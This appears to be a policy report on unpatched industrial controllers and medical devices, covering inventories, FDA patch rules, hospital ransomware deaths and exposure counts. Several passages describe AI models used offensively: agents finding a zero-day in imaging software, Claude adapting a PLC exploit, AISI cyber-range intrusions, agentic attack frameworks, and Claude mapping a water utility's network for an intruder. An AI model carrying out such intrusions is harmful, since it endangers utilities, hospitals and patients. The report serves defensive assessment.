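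Many plants can't complete the table because they don't know what equipment they own. In TXOne's survey, 46% of executives named poor visibility and control of their equipment as an obstacle to patching. Only compatibility with products past their end of support ranked higher, at 51%. Christopher found that 31% of respondents had no central list of the points where people can connect to their industrial systems from outside. Engineering workstations are easy to miss. Dragos finds that organisations often class them as office computers merely because they run Windows.

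Pauna and Moulinos report that plants often forbid network scanning, the obvious way to build an inventory, because a scan might disrupt the equipment. Monitoring normal traffic is safer, and 47% of the respondents Parsons cites look for vulnerabilities this way. But it misses devices that send no traffic, and a Modbus controller may never send its firmware version. Someone then has to read the labels in person or connect to each device during a shutdown.

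Matching the inventory to manufacturers' notices is also difficult. Huff and colleagues found that 74% of the notices for KEV flaws were ordinary web pages, and only about 13% came in a format that software can match to an equipment list. Staff have to compare the rest by hand.

Software components inside the products are the hardest to find. A substation device may contain the libIEC61850 library even if its label and manual don't mention it, so an owner who reads about a flaw in the library has no reason to think the device is affected. Only the maker can say for certain what is inside, and it may be slow to answer or out of business. Until the maker replies, the assessor should list such devices as unknown and plan to protect them as if no fix will come.

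## Assessing medical devices and the hospitals that depend on them

Like a factory owner, a hospital usually has to wait for the manufacturer to fix a device. A faulty fix could injure a patient, so the manufacturer has to show that the device still works safely. But in the attacks researchers have documented, patients came to harm mainly because the hospital lost the use of its ordinary computers, many of which its own staff can patch.

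### From a flaw in a component to an updated pump

In the US, the maker of a medical device must validate every change to its software, which means showing that the changed device still does its job. According to a fact sheet from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, this includes changes to software the maker bought from another company. If a scanner runs on Windows, the scanner's maker, not Microsoft, has to check that a Windows patch is safe to use in it.

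Hospitals may also patch devices themselves. The FDA accepts that they sometimes need to, and recommends that they work closely with the maker. In practice they usually wait for the maker's patch, because they don't have the source code for a pump or a patient monitor, and few could test whether a patched pump still gives the right dose. The review *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps* warns that an update can stop a device from working.

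Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi (2023), in *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*, outline how a patch gets from the software supplier to the ward. For an infusion pump, which delivers drugs at a set rate, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The supplier of the component releases a fix. Even this can go wrong, as it did with the DCMTK imaging toolkit, which had a public fix but no release that makers could adopt.

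2. The pump's maker finds out which models contain the component and studies how the fix would affect them.

3. The maker builds the new pump software, tests it and obtains any certification it needs.

4. The maker tells its customers, sometimes through a formal recall. The message may not reach the person who looks after the pumps. Two years into a recall of ventilators for a safety problem unrelated to hacking, the maker still could not account for 8,957 of them.

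5. The hospital tests the update with its own network and procedures, and plans how to treat patients while the pumps are out of use.

6. Staff install the update on every pump. Some models can receive it over the network, but others need a technician to find each one, and a pump may be attached to a patient when the technician arrives.

The only figure for the whole delay comes from the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers, which said in June 2026 that the average time to apply a critical security update to hospital equipment was 491 days (Hodson (2026), in *Siemens Healthineers Receives ARPA-H Contract to Boost Cyber Resilience in Healthcare Devices*). The company has an interest in the answer, and gave the figure while announcing a $6.9 million government-backed project to simulate hospital work and find the best time to patch each machine. A few very old machines may account for much of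 the average. Siemens Healthineers attributes the delay to understaffed security teams and to clinical staff who put off updates for fear of disrupting their work.

### Whether regulators forbid patching

In the US, the FDA does not typically need to review a change to a medical device that only strengthens security. It writes that makers "can always update a medical device for cybersecurity", and it lists as a myth the common claim that they can't patch a device without going back to the regulator. A maker that adds new clinical functions in the same update may need a review, which is a good reason to release security fixes separately.

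The claim that the FDA delays patches probably persists because manufacturers take a long time to test them, and to a hospital this looks the same as waiting for a regulator. A buyer whose supplier blames the FDA for a delay should ask whether the supplier has filed anything for review and why the patch needed it.

US law now also requires makers of many new devices to provide patches. Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. Under the text published by govinfo, the maker must:

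- release patches for known, unacceptable flaws "on a reasonably justified regular cycle";
- release patches for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle;
- give the government a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial and open-source components in the device.

A list of a device's software components would help a hospital check whether a newly announced flaw affects the device, but section 524B requires the maker to give the list to the government, not to hospitals. The section also sets no minimum number of years for which the maker must keep issuing patches.

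The larger gap is in devices already in use. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the requirement applies to applications for clearance or approval from 29 March 2023. A maker can therefore keep selling a model that the FDA cleared in 2021 without meeting section 524B, unless it changes the model enough to need a new application. Makers of older devices still have a general duty under the FDA's quality rules to address risks, including security risks. The agency's 2026 guidance, which Innolitics republished as *2026 cybersecurity guidance* (2026), also covers devices that need no application, but its recommendations are not binding.

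If pumps last ten years and hospitals replace a tenth of them each year, about 63% of the pumps in use in December 2026 would be older than the rule, even if every pump sold since March 2023 complied. With a 15-year life, the share would be 75%. The true shares are probably higher because hospitals can still buy models from before the rule.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also makes the maker responsible for a device's software, including its security. It sorts devices into four risk classes, I (the lowest risk), IIa, IIb and III, which includes pacemakers. Unlike section 524B, it doesn't specify a patch cycle, and the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to provide fixes doesn't apply to medical devices.

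### Counting devices with known flaws

There seems to be no independent count of medical devices with flaws from CISA's KEV catalog. The best peer-reviewed work covers known flaws whether or not attackers have used them. Bracciale and colleagues searched 92 million public purchase records from 36 countries, going back to 2010, for devices named in CISA's security notices. They found 14,478 purchases of these devices by 1,241 health facilities.

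The number of these purchases is not the number of vulnerable devices, because one purchase may cover several devices, or only spare parts for a device the hospital already had, and the records don't show whether anyone installed a patch later. Italy and Romania account for 76% of the matches, largely because they publish detailed purchase records. The paper also gives the number of distinct flaws as 661 in its summary but 150 in its results.

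Bracciale and colleagues found that flaws in devices were announced an average of 3.2 years after the devices were bought. A device may have had the flaw when the hospital bought it, so an attacker who found the flaw first could have had years to use it. Earlier discovery by the maker would have closed that gap, which even instant patching after the announcement could not do. AI could help makers find flaws earlier, but they would still have to produce fixes.

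The flaws were also more severe than usual, with about 20% rated critical, compared with 9.8% of flaws in all kinds of software. The most common type was a password built into the software that the hospital can't change and that may be the same on every unit.

Other figures are much weaker. Siemens Healthineers' announcement puts the share of hospital equipment with critical flaws at 53%. The 2024 review *Vulnerability to Cyberattacks and Sociotechnical Solutions for Health Care Systems* reports that 85% of medical organisations use outdated operating systems or infrastructure, but it takes the figure from earlier papers, and an organisation with a single old computer could count towards it. The review also wrongly attributes the WannaCry infections in English hospitals to Windows XP, so its figures on old systems need checking before use.

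Two further reviews confirm that unsupported devices exist but don't count them. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* describes health systems that still depend on Windows 7, and *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* mentions medical devices running Windows XP. Lansweeper's Windows 10 figure for healthcare includes office PCs, so a hospital that needs a number for medical devices will have to count its own.

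### Tampering with a device

Researchers have shown that an attacker could change the treatment some devices deliver. Bracciale and colleagues cite insulin pumps whose settings a remote attacker could alter, with possibly fatal results. They also cite Douglas McKee and Philippe Laulheret's analysis of a hospital infusion pump. The pump's designers had guarded against memory faults but trusted all data that reached it over its communication link. One of its flaws was that it had no authentication, so it did not check who was sending it data.

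There seems to be no public case of an attacker deliberately harming a patient by tampering with a device. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the broadest search for harm, reviewed 59 studies of real attacks in 13 countries and 184 relevant Reddit posts. Some of the 316 harms it lists involved medical devices. For example, radiotherapy machines stopped and staff lost access to fetal monitors. But patients suffered because the equipment was unavailable, not because an intruder had changed a dose.

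A lack of known cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have happened than it would be for office computers. Older and smaller devices often lack the processing power or battery life to run software that detects an attack or records what happened, according to the perfusion review. If an intruder killed a patient by changing a pump's rate, the hospital might blame a fault or a nurse's mistake. Straw and colleagues searched for attacks on hospitals and clinics, so their review could easily miss an attack on one person's insulin pump at home.

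AI is already finding flaws in medical software, mostly in systems that store or process images and records. In October 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw that exposed sensitive data in hospital software used worldwide, but did not name the vendor (Bruce (2026), in *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). A month later, a doctor's blog reported a recall of imaging software over a flaw that put patients' diagnostic records at risk, though it did not mention AI (Yesil (2026), in *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk*).

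Attackers have used AI in the same way. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) describes an intrusion that Amazon reconstructed from the attackers' unprotected control panel. The operator, probably linked to China, chose the targets and the goal. AI agents then found an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a server that research teams use to label scans, and needed about 11 minutes to start writing files to it. In a later session, they gained full control of a university's server.

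MONAI Label is a research tool and does not treat patients, but its users had the same problem as a hospital with an old pump. The developers added a fix to the source code on 19 October, but a month later there was still no fixed version to install. Users could protect themselves by turning on the login, which is off by default, and blocking outside access.

### Losing the hospital's ordinary computers

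When ransomware disables a hospital's computers, staff may be unable to see patient records, test results or scans, and the hospital often turns ambulances away. Such attacks are uncommon for any one hospital. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports 163 victims among 4,531 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021, or 3.6% in six years. According to the University of Minnesota, 44% of ransomware attacks on US health care providers in that period disrupted care.

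The strongest evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which combines a database of these attacks with claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. It focuses on patients already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted.

At attacked hospitals, the study measured the difference in death rates between patients still in hospital on a given day and those who had already gone home. It then subtracted the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack, because patients still in hospital tend to be sicker, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison.

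The estimated increase was 1.27 deaths per 100 patients compared with similar hospitals in the same state, and 1.40 compared with hospitals attacked later. About 3.7% of patients in the samples died in hospital, so these are increases of 34% and 38%. The appendix by Neprash and colleagues gives a standard error of 0.44 for the first estimate, which implies a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 extra deaths per 100 patients. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

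In an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, the increase was only 21% with a broader comparison group, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The draft also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the extra patients who died in hospital might otherwise have died soon after leaving, or the 30-day measure may have been too imprecise to detect a rise.

Straw and colleagues cite the team's estimate that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, about one a month. The true total is probably higher because the claims data leave out most younger people and anyone in a private Medicare plan.

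Ransomware attacks also affect neighbouring hospitals. In May 2021, ransomware disabled a group of four hospitals in San Diego for four weeks. Two studies examined a pair of nearby hospitals that were not attacked: *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) and *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024). Both compared the four weeks of the attack with the four weeks before and after it. The last two rows of the table come from the 2024 study.

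| At the two neighbouring hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Suspected strokes | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| Cardiac arrests outside hospital | 10 | 22 | 12 |
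| Of these, survivors with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The hospitals scanned suspected stroke patients as quickly as before, even though many more arrived. The fall in good outcomes after cardiac arrest, from 40% to 4.5%, is alarming but is based on a handful of patients. Pham and colleagues also lacked full data on how long the ambulances took and whether bystanders had started resuscitation. McGlave and colleagues studied many attacks and found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals, so the San Diego figures may reflect a small group of very urgent cases, or chance.

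The length of the outage probably matters a great deal. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals. Dameff and colleagues note that it found no difference in deaths after an attack that ended within a day. Recovery from other attacks can take much longer. Drug Topics' *The Effect of Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals and Adjacent Health Systems* reports that attacked hospitals in California needed eight weeks to return to their usual number of patients, compared with two to three weeks in McGlave and colleagues' national data.

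A faulty software update can also disable a hospital's computers without any attack. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals that day. About a fifth of the online services the study examined were directly involved in patient care. A hospital that responds to AI by installing every update everywhere at once takes on this risk, which it can limit by updating a few computers first.

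### What faster discovery changes

Faster discovery of flaws by AI makes both dangers worse, but for now the loss of ordinary computers is likely to cause more deaths. Ransomware groups already attack hospitals for money, and a new flaw in common office software or a firewall gives them another way in. They also use deceptive emails and stolen passwords, which limits the effect of new flaws. In Verizon's data for all industries, 31% of break-ins started with a flaw. If that share also held for hospitals and AI doubled the number of those break-ins, attacks would rise by 31%. Based on figures for 2016 to 2021, that would mean 21 to 24 more deaths among Medicare patients over six years, if the new attacks were as harmful as the old ones.

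AI may increase the ability to tamper with medical devices more than the ability to carry out other attacks, because tampering used to require rare expertise. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that AI has found widespread flaws in the built-in software of connected devices. A flaw in a pump can also remain useful to attackers for years after one in a laptop would have been fixed. But a criminal who wants a ransom can already get one by encrypting the hospital's records, without learning how a pump works. The people most likely to use a device flaw are those who want to injure someone, and AI does not obviously increase their number.

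A hospital can reduce the harm from losing its computers without patching its medical devices. It can patch its office PCs and servers promptly, and shorten an outage by keeping backups that attackers can't reach. Staff can practise working on paper for weeks. They can also keep offline copies of allergy lists and chemotherapy plans, since Straw and colleagues found cases of doctors reconstructing doses from memory. Neighbouring hospitals can agree in advance how to share ambulances. These measures help just as much when a faulty update causes the outage.

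Tampering is harder to prevent without a fix. The usual advice is in the headline of Zorz's (2026) interview with Davy Preuveneers, a researcher at KU Leuven: *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*. That can work for a scanner on a hospital network, but an insulin pump goes home with the patient, where the hospital doesn't control its surroundings.

Tight budgets limit what hospitals can do about either danger. The perfusion review puts their usual profit margin at 1 to 3%. In *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, Geller (2026) quotes experts who blame the crisis on poor regulation and hospital mergers as well as a lack of funds. Hospitals in one group often share computer systems, so one attack can affect several of them. The 74 attacks in McGlave and colleagues' data hit 163 hospitals, and a single attack hit 22. If a patient's local hospital loses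 its computers, the next one may therefore have lost them too.

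## Judging which unpatched systems attackers can reach and want to attack

For about a decade, researchers warned that outsiders could take over thousands of industrial controllers on the public internet, but very few people tried. Most of these devices were unpatched, and many accepted commands from any sender. Anyone judging the danger from unpatched equipment has to know why most attackers left it alone and whether AI has changed their reasons.

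### Why mass attacks stayed rare

*When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas, 2020) studied both industrial devices and the criminals who might attack them. Mirai is malware that took over an estimated 600,000 webcams, routers and similar devices in 2016, mostly by guessing passwords.

One study used stored internet scans to follow more than 10,000 industrial devices, about a tenth of those visible, from December 2015 to March 2020. Over 60% stayed online at the same address for years, which gave attackers plenty of time to study them. Fewer than 25% ever received a software update, and most updates went to controllers that run buildings.

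| Devices on the internet | At least one update seen | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens PLCs | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Allen-Bradley PLCs, made by Rockwell | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Tridium building controllers | 22.3% or 29.6%, depending on the scan | 5.7% |

Dodson and colleagues suggest that one contractor often maintains a building's whole control system and can test an update on all of it, whereas a contract for a PLC may cover a single machine. The PLC figures are rough, because only about 30% of the Siemens devices reported a serial number that the team could follow, and the Allen-Bradley records leave out devices that went offline before December 2018. Still, the PLC figures are so low that Wang and colleagues' figure of just under 30% patched within 60 days is probably far too high for PLCs.

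The team then looked for signs of attackers:

- **Decoys.** The security company SecuriOT ran 120 honeypots in 22 countries. In the year to March 2019 they recorded about 80,000 interactions, of which about 1,000 tried to change how the equipment behaved. All but nine of those were versions of Mirai trying to log in to a decoy router. The nine used an industrial protocol.
- **Crime forums.** A search of more than 70 million posts from over ten years turned up fewer than 30 relevant discussions.
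- **Infected machines.** Mirai was active at about 150,000 internet addresses a day. Fewer than 1% of them also had an industrial device, and none of the infected machines was searching for industrial devices.

These methods would miss some attackers. A group that wants to damage a particular power station has no reason to touch a decoy, and the forum search covered only English posts on public forums. The study also left out well-known attacks such as Stuxnet, because the attackers went through Windows computers to reach controllers that were not on the internet. Its conclusion therefore applies to criminals who attack many devices at once.

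### The economics of attacking controllers

To explain attackers' lack of interest in industrial devices, Dodson and colleagues compared seven earlier mass attacks and criminal campaigns, including Mirai and WannaCry. They identified 14 conditions that had helped these succeed, covering the devices, the attackers' motives, and the attackers' tools and skills. In 2020, industrial devices met several of these conditions, because they were online for years, slow to receive patches and had many known flaws, but they did not meet others.

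The variety of exposed devices was one obstacle for attackers. The largest group from a single maker, Allen-Bradley, had fewer than 10,000 devices. An attack program for one family of controllers might work on a few thousand machines, while there were 2.5 billion Android devices in the world.

An attacker also needed thousands of dollars' worth of test equipment and someone with the knowledge and time to write an exploit for it. The effects of an exploit were hard to predict because each controller is part of a different physical process. A criminal who wanted to keep using a hijacked device could accidentally stop a pump and alert its owner.

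Criminals also had little profit to make from attacking industrial controllers. Most controllers hold no customer records and have too little computing power to mine cryptocurrency. If an attacker locks a controller, the factory can replace it as it would a broken one. A criminal who wants a ransom from the factory can encrypt its Windows computers with existing tools, which is easier than attacking the controllers and has shut down production before.

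The model is a checklist on which Dodson and colleagues marked each condition as met, partly met or unmet. They gave the conditions no weights, so nobody can use it to calculate how many must change before attacks begin. They did use it to predict that attackers' interest would grow as manufacturers adopted common software and more powerful hardware. At least 360 types of device already supported CODESYS, a program that runs the control logic on equipment from several makers, so a flaw in it could be useful against all of them. The team also warned that one skilled person can change the situation quickly by publishing a tool, as Mirai's author did.

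### Which obstacles AI removes

Even if manufacturers never standardise their devices, AI might overcome that variety by making it easy to adapt an exploit from one model to the next. Forescout tested this in September 2026. Its researchers already had a working exploit for a WAGO controller, based on a 2021 flaw in its file-transfer software. They asked Claude to adapt the exploit to a related WAGO model, and gave it that model's firmware and a real unit to test on, but no source code.

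Claude succeeded only with a lot of expert help. Researchers steered it away from dead ends, supplied parts of the analysis and switched from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the more capable Opus 4.6. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* gives these figures for the whole exploit, but they exclude the earlier stages and the researchers' pay. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that the model needed help with both what to exploit and how to exploit it.

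Once Claude could run its own code on the controller, it produced two working demonstrations in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for a program to control the device remotely, and one of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the controller. An attacker who needs several spare controllers because of such accidents still has to pay for them. An accident on a victim's controller would end the attack or cause damage the attacker did not plan.

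Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. However, the models it used were not the strongest of their time, and the company expects the need for expert help to fall. The experiment covered one exploit and two similar products from the same maker, so it can't show how well AI would work on a completely different controller.

| Obstacle in 2020 | Effect of AI so far |
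|---|---|
| Many different devices | Weaker: AI can adapt an exploit between related models, with expert help |
| Rare expertise | Weaker: AI can explain unfamiliar equipment and analyse its firmware |
| Cost of test equipment | Mostly unchanged |
| Unpredictable physical effects | Somewhat weaker: AI can study manuals, but each plant is different |
| Little to steal or sell | Unchanged, although cheaper attacks need less profit |
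| Risk of prosecution | No clear change |

Suppose an exploit for one family of controllers costs $50,000 to develop and works on 3,000 exposed devices, or about $17 per device. If AI cuts the development cost to $5,000, the cost per device falls to about $1.67. Criminals will still ignore a controller that earns them less than that, but saboteurs don't need to make money, so AI is likely to affect sabotage sooner than ordinary crime.

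When attacks are cheap to develop, even rare equipment becomes worth attacking. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, which tests companies' defences, gives the example of a system with only 12 copies in the world. He puts the effort of attacking a single target with an AI model at "$3 and three minutes" (Alspach, 2026, *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). This is a figure of speech, and the last stage of Forescout's experiment alone took more than 170 times as much money and time.

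### Simulated attacks on industrial networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack by themselves on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, has an industrial target. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

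The first reported completion came in May 2026, when a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. Ten attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The same version completed AISI's other range, a 32-step attack on a company network, in six of ten attempts, compared with three completions by the early version. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports AISI's estimate that the 32 steps would take a person about 20 hours.

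Both ranges were easier to attack than a real plant in important ways. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results cover only what happens after an intruder gets in. However, AISI capped the early version at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt and expected it to do better with more.

AISI has since built a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates an office network with strengthened defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to find. In December, Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, names them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The test does not measure skill with controllers, but intruders often have to cross an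 office network to reach a plant, and the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network in Cooling Tower.

### What attackers did in 2026

The most damaging reported attacks on exposed controllers seem to have needed no advanced skill. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers with suspected links to Iran attacked drinking-water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states. Some operators temporarily could not monitor their systems, and some had to briefly stop supplying water or deal with sewage floods. ITPro, apparently describing the same campaign, reports that the attackers targeted PLCs on the public internet, changed their network addresses, and turned on and set passwords. The owners had presumably left the passwords off, in which case a patch would not have kept the attackers out. Neither report says the attackers used AI.

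ITPro also reports that in August the US National Security Agency warned of an active threat to Siemens PLCs. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) cites an advisory on Siemens S7 controllers, probably the same warning, and an incident involving a Canadian water valve. It argues that the year's evidence points to reachable devices as a bigger problem than unpatched ones. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy for industrial companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though it would presumably also find clients if patching were the main problem.

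Then, in October and November, attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators at supermarkets and food suppliers across Europe and the UK. According to DomainTools Investigations' *Cold Trajectory*, they got into monitoring and management systems made by Danfoss and Copeland. The attacks spoiled food and affected blood banks.

The refrigeration attacks fit the 2020 economic model well because they avoided most of the obstacles it describes. Many sites used the same two makers' systems, and warming a refrigerator has much the same effect everywhere. If the attackers wanted to cause disruption, they also had no need to make money. The scarcity of mass attacks before 2020 is therefore no longer a reliable guide to how attackers will treat standard equipment installed at many sites.

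### Automated attack tools

Governments issued several warnings in late 2026 about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models carry out many stages of an intrusion. ARTEX is one of the most common. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published on 30 November, reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. The alert does not specify whether any attackers reached industrial controllers, and an attack on a power company's email would count as an incident at a critical infrastructure organisation.

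CISA states that AI hacking tools let attackers work faster, hit more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change the methods attackers use or the vulnerabilities they target. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

Britain's NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes it as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that best practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen. Many attackers ran their AI tools on cheap open models. Their activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier.

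Patching does not stop an attacker who has a valid password. Ampyx Cyber lists the weaknesses the NCSC described, including passwords left in published code, wrong settings, and default or missing authentication. It also summarises a Microsoft report on a China-aligned group that used ARTEX to try to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 organisations at 2,900 attempts a minute.

### Exposure or unpatched flaws

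The 2026 cases suggest that attackers relied more on exposure, weak passwords and missing authentication than on unpatched flaws, at least when they attacked controllers directly. But the evidence is thin. The US water attacks are the only industrial case here with a reasonably clear account of how the attackers got in, and the warnings about automated tools mostly concern office networks and cloud accounts.

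Flaws still matter a great deal in office networks. The PaperCut and MONAI Label attackers both got in through flaws, but they also needed a system they could reach. Taking the systems off the internet would have stopped either attack, whereas a patch would have helped only where one existed, and it would not protect a controller that obeys any sender. It is therefore better to count exposed systems before counting flaws.

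Attackers take the easiest route, so the 2026 cases show only what they do while thousands of devices are open to anyone. If owners closed those openings, some attackers would give up and others would turn to flaws, which AI makes easier to exploit. The small role of flaws in past attacks on controllers therefore does not prove that owners can safely leave those devices unpatched.

The timing of the official statements supports this caution. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC was still attributing the new attacks to old weaknesses. But in December it responded to AISI's Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC,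 2026). The NCSC's two posts are compatible because the November post describes the tools attackers were using, while the December post describes the strongest models AISI had tested.

### From 134,000 exposed hosts to likely targets

Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted about 134,000 exposed industrial hosts in 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber. A host here is an internet address where an industrial system responds. The count is a useful starting point, but it is not the number of vulnerable devices in the world or the number that attackers are likely to target.

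Counts like this depend heavily on method. Rodda and Mavroudis, using a different search engine, found only about half as many devices in 2025. Some search results are not industrial devices. In June 2019, Dodson and colleagues searched Shodan for the port (a numbered channel) that EtherNet/IP normally uses, and only 8,501 of the 55,989 results answered as EtherNet/IP devices should. They did not find this problem with Censys, but any scan can include honeypots.

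Scans also miss devices. About half of the internet-connected devices that use BACnet, a building automation protocol, answer on ports that the standard scans did not check. Scans also miss equipment behind a firewall or a shared address. One study of internet traffic suggested that the roughly 100,000 devices visible to scans in 2020 might be a small fraction of those sending insecure industrial messages over the internet.

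An assessor can narrow the count by asking which hosts are real, which of those attackers know how to use, and which are worth attacking. The shares in the table are invented to show the method. The middle column shows a case where few attackers understand industrial equipment, and the last column shows one where AI supplies that expertise.

| Hosts left after each step | Expertise scarce | Expertise cheap |
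|---|---|---|
| Exposed industrial hosts | 134,000 | 134,000 |
| Real devices (90%) | 120,600 | 120,600 |
| Attackers know how to use them (10% or 80%) | 12,060 | 96,480 |
| Worth the trouble (5% or 10%) | 603 | 9,648 |

The number of likely targets grows sixteenfold even though no device has become more exposed. The share worth attacking doubles because attackers accept smaller gains when attacks cost less. If owners took half the hosts offline at random, the final number would halve in both columns. They could reduce it further by starting with the devices in the last row.

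For a real sector, the assessor needs evidence for each step:

- **Reachable.** The owner can scan its own internet addresses, but should also ask which devices have mobile connections. Nearly 60% of the Allen-Bradley devices in the 2020 study were online through a mobile network, where an ordinary check of the company's network may miss them.
- **Usable.** A device is usable if it accepts commands without a login, still has its default password, or has a flaw for which an exploit exists. After Forescout's experiment, an exploit for a closely related model should count too.
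- **Worth attacking.** This depends on what the device controls and who would benefit from its failure. A pump that supplies a town matters to a saboteur. A refrigerator controller matters more if thousands of shops have the same one.

The shares are not independent. A small water utility may have both an exposed controller and no password on it because it has no security staff. Multiplying national averages would understate the danger to such utilities.

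Many owners also put their devices online on purpose, to monitor a remote site without sending someone there. Dodson and colleagues point out that basic security equipment could cost as much as the controller, and that an owner generally needed it at both ends of the connection. Hardly any attacks were on record in 2020, so declining to buy the equipment may have been rational then, but that decision is harder to defend after the water and refrigeration attacks.

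### Why isolated devices still matter

An intruder on the office network may still be able to reach a controller that no scan can find. In January 2026, an attacker broke into the office systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico and used Claude to explore the network, according to an investigation by Dragos that Alspach describes. Claude identified an industrial gateway and the platform that managed the equipment, and the attacker started researching how to get in. The attacker did not need to know beforehand that the gateway existed or what it was for.

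*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes an October test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which AI models got from a compromised device at the edge of a network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Booz Allen, which sells security services, ran the test in its own laboratory. The test shows that unfamiliar industrial equipment need not slow an AI agent down much, but it can't show how often an agent would succeed in a working plant.

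Internal routes also put many devices at risk at once. A plant might have 200 controllers, one of them on the internet. Taking that one offline protects it from direct attack over the internet but leaves all 200 within reach of someone inside the network. If the yearly chance of an intruder entering the office network is 4%, and a quarter of intruders get through to the control network, the chance of losing control of the whole plant is 1% a year. If AI agents raise that share to three-quarters, the chance rises to 3%, even with no controllers left on the internet.

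For each controller described as isolated, assessors should identify which computers can send it commands and who can reach those computers. An engineering workstation that also receives email in practice connects the controller to the internet, even if the network diagram shows no connection. A controller with no network connection is much safer, although a technician's laptop can still carry malware to it.

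Flaws in isolated controllers also matter, because an exploit can give an intruder more control than ordinary commands do. In earlier research, Forescout described how an attacker could use the same 2021 flaw to bypass a movable bridge's safety system. The company advised most organisations at the time to give such attacks low priority because they took so much skill and effort, but it now advises them to reconsider.

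## Protecting systems that cannot be patched

The owner of an unpatchable controller can still limit who can reach it and which commands get through, and can prepare to run the process without it. Operators usually start with measures that cost little and don't require changes to the controller. In the table, "all" refers to four situations: the owner has neglected to apply a fix, the fix has to wait, no fix will be released, or the device is insecure by design.

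| Measure | Systems it helps | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the device off the internet | All | Loss of easy remote access | The device answers a connection from outside |
| Put remote access behind one entry point | All | A gateway that somebody patches quickly | A contractor has another way in |
| Divide the network | All | Engineers' time, possible interruptions | An ordinary office computer can connect to a controller |
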